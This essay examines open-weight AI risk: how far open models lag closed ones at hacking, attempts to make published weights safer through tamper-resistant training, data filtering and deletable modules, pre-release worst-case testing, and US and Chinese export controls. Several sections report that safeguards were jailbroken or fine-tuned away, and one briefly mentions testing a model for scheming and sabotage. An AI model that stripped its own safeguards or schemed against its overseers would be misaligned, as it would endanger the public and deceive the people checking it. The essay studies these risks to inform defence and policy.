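Later that month, the institute tested Kimi K3 together with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. They reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it was the best open model so far at hacking but still well behind the leaders:

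| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each one into a working attack. The testers switched off the US models' external filters to see what the models could do, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models. The testers could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it.

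Averages may understate the danger, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best closed models. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 65% chance of at least one success. One success is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and real defenders might notice the failures. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also found mixed results. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but solved nothing in Irregular's harder set of tests.

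By September, another open model had come closer to Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that Z.ai's new model could build complete attacks without human help, about five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which benefits if people think open models are dangerous. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models at hacking, and estimates a slightly longer lag.

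On 8 December, Britain's AISI answered the question its July tests had left open. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that Moonshot's latest model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither model completed the hardest one. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out in June. Moonshot had therefore made up a lot of ground since Kimi K3, even though Anthropic's filters still limited what it could learn about hacking from Claude. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42 and that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks.

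### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones in general ability range from about two months to eight. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses fewer tests, some of them private, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier result from the same centre. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka measured the time between the release of each open model's weights and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

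| Source | What it measures | Open models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Average of the leaders | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of the leaders since January | 4 |
| Digital Watch, May 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
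| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Overall trend | 4.4 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon's Ergo | 6 |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private. Answers to public tests can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to do well on those tests. Easy tests can also hide a gap altogether. On one set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 got 98.6% and Opus 4.8 got 97.1%, while on the private software test they got 41.7% and 60.7%.

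An open model can also be ahead in one skill and behind in another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 at designing web pages and other user interfaces. Kimi K3's poor results on ExploitBench came out a week later. The lag therefore needs to be measured separately for each dangerous skill. The figures for hacking can't be used to estimate how long open models would take to match a closed model's knowledge of biological viruses.

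It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used other groups' data, it shrank over two years to between four and eight months. AISI's own tests found a narrower gap for hacking in 2026 than in 2025. But Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, and one unusually strong release can change any of these figures.

Raschka notes that the true gap between laboratories may be longer, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But defenders can use only the time after they get access. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, but the extra 29 days gave defenders no more warning, because attackers could already download the weights.

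### How long defenders have

Suppose a company gives defenders a dangerous new model on 1 January and withholds it from everyone else. If the lag is four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent will arrive between 1 May and 1 August. Whether that leaves enough time depends on how long the defensive work takes:

| Defence programme | Finishes | If the open model arrives on 1 May | If it arrives on 1 August |
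|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 April | 1 month to spare | 4 months to spare |
| 9 months | 1 October | 5 months late | 2 months late |

Project Glasswing, for example, began in April 2026, and GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later. A three-month programme starting that April would have finished about two months before GLM-5.3 arrived, but a nine-month one would run until January 2027, about four months too late.

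Defenders have to find flaws, write patches and get them installed. If finding a flaw takes one month, writing a patch takes another, and getting hospitals and small businesses to install it takes seven, the whole programme takes nine months. Speeding up installation would then help defenders more than a better model for finding flaws. A lag of a few months gives very little protection against a danger that needs years of defensive work, as Amodei expects a new pandemic virus would.

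A company can gain time by involving defenders before it announces the model. Two extra months would leave the nine-month programme zero to three months late instead of two to five. But all these calculations hold only if the weights stay secret. If someone steals and publishes them after one month, even the three-month programme finishes two months late.

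## Making weights safer to publish

Withholding a model gives defenders a few months. A developer that plans to publish anyway, or expects a rival to publish something similar, therefore has good reason to make the weights less dangerous. Most safeguards for hosted models don't help with this. The most promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. This seems to work fairly well for biology but may not work for hacking.

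### What a download leaves behind

A hosted model's filters, account checks and monitoring are separate software, so they do not come with the weights. People who download a model run it with software they choose themselves.

Developers can still publish filters to go with their models. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) recommends adding one, such as Llama Guard, especially to products with many users. A filter can help protect a company with a public chatbot from its own users, but it does nothing against an attacker who runs the model themselves.

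A model's trained refusals are in its weights, so they are still there after someone downloads it. But training a model to refuse mostly changes how it uses its knowledge rather than removing that knowledge, and further training can reverse this. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. People can also weaken safeguards by accident, since fine-tuning a model on harmless business documents sometimes makes it refuse less.

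Some open models refuse few harmful requests even before anyone tries to remove their safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in hosted models from xAI and Google, though those companies can still patch them.

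### Training refusals to survive tampering

In tamper-resistant training, a developer tries to produce a model whose safeguards, such as refusals, survive later changes to its weights, or one that stops working properly if someone removes those safeguards. Many methods simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights to make the attack less effective. No safeguard can survive unlimited retraining, so the realistic aim is to make tampering slow and expensive enough that most attackers give up.

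People who propose these defences often report that they withstand long attacks. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning when other researchers test them. (In each step, the program processes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly.) The teams also use different attacks and measures of success, which makes their results hard to compare.

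*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five that other researchers had already hardened against tampering. The team tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, from harmless customisation to deliberate attacks, and searched for the settings that did the most damage. They then scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly it complied. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that complies but has lost much of its knowledge poses little threat.

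In the worst case, every model scored above 0.74. The best hardened model used a method called TAR, which lowered the worst-case score of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model from 0.88 to 0.76. But before anyone tampered with it, the hardened model got about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the ordinary version, so few people would want to use it.

Hossain and colleagues also re-implemented seven defences and applied each to three models. None reliably resisted the full attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some did better against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful. One defence, once tuned for this attack, cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might therefore stop users from damaging a model's safeguards by accident, but they would not stop a determined attacker. Larger models seem no safer,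 since a 70-billion-weight Llama model reached a harmfulness score of 0.93 in a preliminary test.

These scores measure how willing a model is to help and how convincing it sounds, not whether its instructions would work. A model with 8 billion weights may well give confident but wrong answers about virology. The tests also covered only defences that make a model refuse, so the results aren't evidence against methods that leave it without dangerous knowledge.

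### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Data filtering means removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, is the most thorough public test. The researchers tried to produce models that knew little about biological weapons. To avoid handling dangerous information, they worked with related but fairly harmless facts, such as how scientists modify viruses in the laboratory.

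A modern training set has hundreds of millions of documents, too many to examine closely, so the team filtered them in two stages. A simple program first searched each document for keywords such as "pathogen", which a language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these words to raise concern and went straight into the training data. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then sorted the rest into worrying documents and ordinary biology. This second stage used 0.83% as much computing as training the main model.

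The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered data. The strictest filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the keyword search had caught, 8% to 9% of the total. A milder filter used both stages for the last part of training, where it removed about 5% of the documents.

The standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The team therefore removed questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone. It also made a harder version in which a model had to judge each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

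Next, they tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the relevant science over 10,000 steps. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected only by later safety training. One of those later defences, circuit breaking, is meant to scramble a model's processing of harmful topics. It soon failed even when the team fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles, which taught the filtered models none of the missing material.

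The 10,000-step attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 an hour for each chip. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting the text is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the computing. The papers they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, including the test questions, and material on real weapons would be harder to collect. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need, though a government weapons programme would presumably have plenty.

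A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can use information supplied in its prompt, even if it never learned that information in training. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the summary that contained each answer. Circuit breaking helped here, but no combination of defences held when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

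How much this matters depends on the attacker. Someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. But a novice may not know which paper to look for or how to apply it. Human experts are better than novices at searching for technical answers, and Casper and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether large models trained on a subject are also better at searching for answers about it. If they are, a filtered model with a web browser would still be less dangerous than an unfiltered one.

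Filtering also works better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive and may need to recognise abuse to avoid it.

### Larger models and the gpt-oss result

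The *Deep Ignorance* models were small and could do little except answer questions. A larger model might work out the missing facts from the remaining data. The evidence so far is encouraging, though it comes from tests on harmless subjects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. It slowed the largest models' learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

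OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had filtered out material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and, separately, roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether the halving had worked by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut in the same way. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

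I don't think this contradicts *Deep Ignorance*. A model trained on half of a large biology library can still learn most of its contents, because important facts appear in many documents. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on their subject, along with a lot of harmless biology. We also can't learn much about OpenAI's weapons filter from the gpt-oss comparison, which was designed to test the halving. But the comparison does show that outsiders learn very little from a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

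### Modules that a developer can delete

Vaccine researchers need much of the knowledge that a biology filter removes. A developer could train one model with virology and one without, but each extra version would require another expensive training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get all the versions from a single run. The paper is a collaboration between the research company AE Studio and Anthropic.

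They add several small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject, alongside a much larger core. With four subjects, the output of this part of the layer is

core(*x*) + *m*₁ · module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ · module₂(*x*) + *m*₃ · module₃(*x*) + *m*₄ · module₄(*x*)

where *x* is the input and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the training text is about virology, the virology module is on and always learns from it, while the core learns from it only about half the time. If the core learned from it more often, the model would be better at virology, but more of that knowledge would remain after the developer deleted the module. When the text is about an ordinary subject, the core always learns from it, and a random module is occasionally on too, so that the core works properly with or without the modules. After training, the developer can remove the virology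 knowledge by deleting the virology module from each layer.

The team tried this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Their 800-million-weight model behaved much like five separately filtered models but took a fifth as much computing to train. Switching its four modules on or off gave 16 possible combinations.

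The team measured a model's knowledge of a subject by finding the point in an ordinary model's training at which it predicted text on that subject equally well. A score of 1 means the model predicts the text as well as the finished ordinary model, and 0.6 means it does as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Even a model that knows no virology will score well above zero on virology papers, because much of their text is ordinary English.

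The modular model's most practical advantage is that it works better than simple filtering when labels are incomplete, which matters because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly. When the team labelled only half of the training data by subject, filtering let the unlabelled sensitive text through, and the filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects that filtering was meant to remove. The modular model scored 0.60. Its modules seem to have absorbed much of the unlabelled text on their subjects because they had already begun to specialise in them.

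Roland and colleagues found that the method worked about as well as filtering in models with up to 5 billion weights, but gpt-oss-120b has more than 20 times as many. Their tests of resistance to tampering used only about half a million tokens of text on each removed subject, about 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They don't yet know how further training to make the model a useful assistant affects the separation.

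For an open release, the developer could delete the dangerous modules, publish the rest of the model and offer the full version to vetted laboratories through its own servers. In its July statement on open weights, Anthropic mentioned this research as a possible way to make them safer. The developer would still have to guard the full version against theft.

### Why biology is easier to remove than hacking

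Thinking Machines argues that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific findings, such as which reagents and conditions make a procedure work. A model learns these from particular documents and can't easily deduce them. If a developer removes those documents from the training data, most users won't notice.

Hacking depends much more on general skill. To break into a system, a model has to understand code, spot mistakes and reliably carry out a long series of commands. Programmers pay for these abilities, and defenders need them to find and repair flaws. A developer could remove every hacking tutorial from the training data and still produce a model that hacks well. A model can also practise hacking on a computer, which shows immediately whether an attack has worked, whereas testing a biological virus takes a laboratory.

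Wallace and colleagues' experiments with gpt-oss fit this account. They tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. In biology, most of the improvement came from stopping its refusals and teaching it to use a web browser better, so access to information mattered a great deal. In hacking, browsing produced something useful only 4% of the time. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon. A company that fixes these faults to sell a better programming assistant will also make the model better at hacking.

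In Roland and colleagues' experiment, the cybersecurity module learned from academic papers on security, while the core learned from ordinary computer code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting security papers, but this does not show that the model became worse at breaking into computers.

A developer worried about hacking probably gains more from giving defenders early access to the model than from filtering its training data. Dangerous biology knowledge looks easier to separate from the rest, but Thinking Machines accepts that a capable enough model might work out what the filter removed.

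### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can find out what attackers might do with its weights by trying it before releasing them. Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss, using OpenAI's best training methods. They played the part of a skilled group that could collect expert data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not train a similar model from scratch. After some further training, gpt-oss refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking.

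The biology version did well on written questions but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. The extra hacking training made little difference. Without hints, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could complete any of OpenAI's simulated attacks on computer networks.

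Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether attackers could train the model to reach what the company calls "High" capability in biology or hacking. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that attackers could not. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The company concluded that it would not, because at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss on most of the tests.

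Three outside reviewers examined the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's gaps. Their training dataset was fairly small, and attackers might do better with more elaborate software around the model. They also did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training, which erred on the side of caution by making gpt-oss look more dangerous in comparison.

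Few developers have done anything similar. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025, and only gpt-oss came with tests of what happens when someone tampers with the weights. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training.

Thinking Machines carried out a less demanding version for Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that it published on 15 July 2026. It ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI examined weapons and hacking, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and the other two covered general misuse and conversations with vulnerable users. The company also fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests and repeated its weapons and hacking tests on them, where they did no better than existing open models.

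This shows what Inkling can do once its refusals are gone, which is the minimum anyone should know before publishing. Unlike OpenAI, Thinking Machines does not describe training the copies to be better at biology or hacking, so the results show less about what a well-funded attacker could add. The model card also gives no scores for the weapons and hacking tests, so readers cannot check the conclusion.

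Thinking Machines compared Inkling's abilities with those of existing open models and considered whether Inkling was easier to use or customise for harm. It concluded that the added risk was not material and published the weights.

### How small steps add up

Thinking Machines' rule is a test of marginal risk. Such a test is sensible for a single release, but the total risk can keep growing if every developer relies on it.

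Suppose a test measures how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that a score of 60 means it could guide a novice through the whole process. The best open model scores 40. Each developer will publish a new model if it scores no more than 5 points above the best open one:

| Release | Best open model so far | New model | Increase | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 44 | 4 | Yes |
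| 2 | 44 | 48 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 48 | 52 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 52 | 56 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 56 | 60 | 4 | Yes |

After five releases, anyone can download a model that helps novices make biological weapons, even though every developer followed the rule correctly. Real tests are also noisy. Some gpt-oss results were uncertain by several points either way, so a developer could easily mistake a real four-point increase for no increase.

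The standard of comparison can change while a developer is still testing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1. During testing, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison, and their results supported its conclusion that gpt-oss was not a significant advance. The same weights might have looked like a bigger step a few weeks earlier. The least careful developer can therefore set the standard for everyone, because each model it publishes makes the next release easier to justify.

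Models can also become easier to use in small steps. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) came out 15 days after Inkling and reached the same conclusion, that the new model added no material risk to what was already available, which by then included Inkling. The smaller model did slightly better than Inkling on several programming tests, and its compressed version could run on one high-end Nvidia chip instead of four. This helps honest users, but it also puts the same abilities within reach of more people.

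Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem in their paper and say that developers should consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds. OpenAI's question about "High" capability is a test of absolute risk. In the example, a fixed limit of 60 would stop the fifth release, however good the other open models were. Developers could also compare each new model with the best open model as of a fixed date. A limit of 5 points on the total increase over the original 40 would stop the second release.

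Both remedies work poorly if only some developers adopt them. Once a careless company has published a model that scores 60, a careful company that withholds its own model gives up the benefits of publishing and prevents little harm. A fixed limit is most useful before anyone has crossed it, and it has to apply to whoever would cross it first. OpenAI's limit applies only to OpenAI, which also wrote it, ran most of the tests and can change it.

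## Export controls on weights and code

OpenAI's limit applied only to OpenAI, but a government can set limits for every company on its territory. Export law lets it act quickly, because most of the powers already exist. In June 2026 the United States used these powers to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and in October China proposed controls on its own companies' strongest models. Such rules can help keep private weights from leaving a country, but they can do very little about weights already on the internet.

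### How an export control works

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Suppose a company in California wants to sell a listed chip to a customer in Vietnam. It looks up the chip's classification to see whether it needs a licence to export it there. It also checks that the buyer is not on a list of restricted recipients and won't use the chip for weapons. If the company needs a licence, it applies to BIS, which can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. Deliberately exporting without a required licence can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

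The rules also apply to sharing controlled source code with foreign persons inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows such code to a visiting researcher from Vietnam, US law treats this as an export to Vietnam, because the researcher can take the knowledge home. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, wherever they were born.

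Export controls generally don't cover information that anyone can get. Once someone has put a program on a public website without restrictions, nobody needs a licence to send it abroad. This is partly because a licence can't keep foreigners from reading what is already public, and partly to avoid conflict with free-speech law. One exception, since 2020, is files that a machine can use directly to make certain gun parts, which stay controlled even when someone posts them online. The Commerce Department could try to write a similar exception for model weights, though it would probably face a constitutional challenge.

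### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also added model weights to the control list for the first time, under the classification 4E091. (The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.)

The new entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 calculations. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 400 trillion calculations a second in practice, 20,000 of them would take nearly five months to reach that threshold. At the same speed, the 2.1 million GPU-hours that OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b would amount to about 3% of it.

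A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, with exemptions for close allies. The rule excluded published weights because BIS judged that the benefits of letting developers publish the open models of the time outweighed the risks. A company would therefore have needed permission to give its weights to one customer in India, but not to publish them for everyone. Few companies would have published a valuable model just to avoid applying for a licence. But while the rule could support a developer's decision to keep its weights private, it could not stop a developer from publishing them.

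The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. So there is no record of how licensing would have worked for weights.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The next attempt came on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched the hosted models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this as the first time the country had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. It reports that the department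 cited a possible jailbreak of the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Officials had reportedly found ways around those safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026).

The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Blocking foreign internet addresses would still have let in a Canadian working in Seattle on a temporary visa, and it would have shut out an American on holiday in Toronto, who was allowed to use the models. That night Anthropic said it had taken the models offline to comply (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

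The US Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic and the government reviewed the national security concerns together, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Customers began to regain access the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

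A rule based on nationality was poorly suited to the problem. A jailbreak that works for a foreign criminal also works for an American one, and the order would have shut out a London hospital's security team along with hostile governments. Commerce may have chosen export law because it could use that power within days. A rule designed for unsafe models would address the flaw in the safeguards and apply to all users.

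The order could also have affected Anthropic's own staff, because it covered foreigners inside the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban denies most engineers access to their own models. This probably overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, who are not foreign persons under the export rules. Even so, a laboratory could suddenly lose the work of a large minority of its researchers.

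### Is using a hosted model an export?

The order depended on a legal theory that lawyers dispute. When a customer in Toronto asks Claude a question, the weights stay on the provider's servers and only the answer crosses the border, so it isn't obvious that anyone has exported the model.

One argument against the theory is that the deemed-export rule covers revealing technology or source code to a foreigner, and a chatbot's user normally sees neither the code nor the weights. BIS's guidance also counts against the theory, since in 2009 it advised cloud companies that renting computing capacity to foreign customers was not in itself an export. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access to controlled technology under the export rules, which suggests that its supporters doubted the existing law covered such access. The bill lapsed in the Senate.

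One argument for the theory is that using a model remotely can give a customer much the same capability as holding the weights. If a model can break into a bank's computers, a foreign intelligence service could use it remotely to do so, at least until the provider notices. Some answers could also be exports themselves. A model that sends a foreign user detailed instructions for making a controlled component has sent controlled technology abroad, and it should make no difference that a machine wrote the instructions.

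That last argument is fairly strong, but it supports controls on particular answers, not on all access. Most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with any listed technology. Controlling all access would need a clearer legal basis, because export rules were mostly written for things people can carry away, and people use a hosted model remotely. Commerce lifted the order after 18 days, so Anthropic had little reason to test the question in court.

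The uncertainty matters to other developers, because Graylin and Rosenwasser say the administration also extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If hosted use counts as an export, the government can, at short notice, stop foreigners from using a closed model without having to show that any weights have left the country. If it doesn't, export law covers the weights and code but not the service.

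### Washington's options against Chinese models

Neither the 2025 rule nor the June order could restrict models that Chinese companies publish. In July, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, US officials threatened the companies themselves. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios alleged distillation and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Officials were also reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

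The Entity List names organisations that nobody may supply with controlled US goods or technology without a licence, which the US Commerce Department often refuses. Adding Moonshot would make it harder for the company to get chips and American software, which might slow its next model, but would not make it illegal to download its current one. Commerce listed Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, in January 2025, and the company still published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 by September.

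Treasury sanctions would go further, because Americans generally may not do business with a sanctioned company. The sanctions could stop an American cloud provider from paying Moonshot for support or a commercial licence. But someone who already has the files doesn't need to do business with Moonshot.

A ban on use would be closer to an import control. Large companies would probably obey it, since they have lawyers and auditors, but a criminal gang would not. American businesses would also lose the use of Chinese open models, which Uren points out they choose because the models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful in cybersecurity. Uren doubts that an outright ban makes sense.

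The accusation of distillation is also a weaker reason for these measures than it seems. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, said he did not think distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. If he is right, punishing distillation would protect American companies' property but would not remove much of the competition or the risk.

In December, Moonshot's models were on Hugging Face, an American site, despite the threats. Uren had predicted in July that the "golden age" of strong open-weight releases was coming to an end, but it had not ended four months later. The more detailed plan to control Chinese models had come from the Chinese government.

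### China's draft list

Since 2001, China has kept a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. In July 2025 it added methods for making lithium-ion batteries. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, interprets this addition as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in those methods.

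On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 more technologies to the country's export controls, 23 of them in AI. The AI entries concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing (商务部, 2026). Companies would not be allowed to export the banned technologies and would need a licence to export the restricted ones.

The detailed thresholds are in the draft's annex, which Rong (荣, 2026) explains in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

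- training it took at least 10^26 calculations, the same number as in the withdrawn US rule;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Models of any size would also be banned from export if they were trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the category most closely tied to national security, and restricted if they were trained on the less sensitive "important data".

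These limits cover several well-known models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion weights, according to Rong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The ranking test is unusual because a model could become controlled, or stop being controlled, as competitors improve. It also covers efficient models that a limit on size or computing would miss.

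Much depends on what the draft counts as an export. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the central question is whether restricted technology moves from China to somewhere abroad. For a restricted model, the answers look like this:

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells answers to foreigners through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | An export, but it may get an automatic licence |
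| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | An export that needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights | An export, but with an automatic licence |
| Shares weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The first row is the opposite of the theory behind the US order in June. Under the Chinese draft, a user in Toronto could keep using a restricted model, because the technology would stay with the company. This is good for Chinese companies' foreign sales and is a more natural reading of "export". But a government worried about what foreigners could do with a hosted model would need another law to stop them.

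The treatment in the fourth row is less restrictive than much of the coverage of a "Chinese AI ban" suggested. The spokesperson said that companies open-sourcing AI technology could more or less export it as soon as they reported it. In the United States, by contrast, a developer can normally publish without telling export officials anything. Under the Chinese draft, the government would learn about a powerful model before publication, and it could later make the licence less automatic without building a new system.

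The draft's treatment of hacking tools looks harder to apply. According to Xinhua's report of the ministry's briefing, the draft would ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. A strong general model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can do both. If the ministries treat it as an ordinary large model, the ban on hacking technology won't cover one of the best hacking tools available. Classifying it as hacking technology would require them to restrict many of the models they say they want companies to publish.

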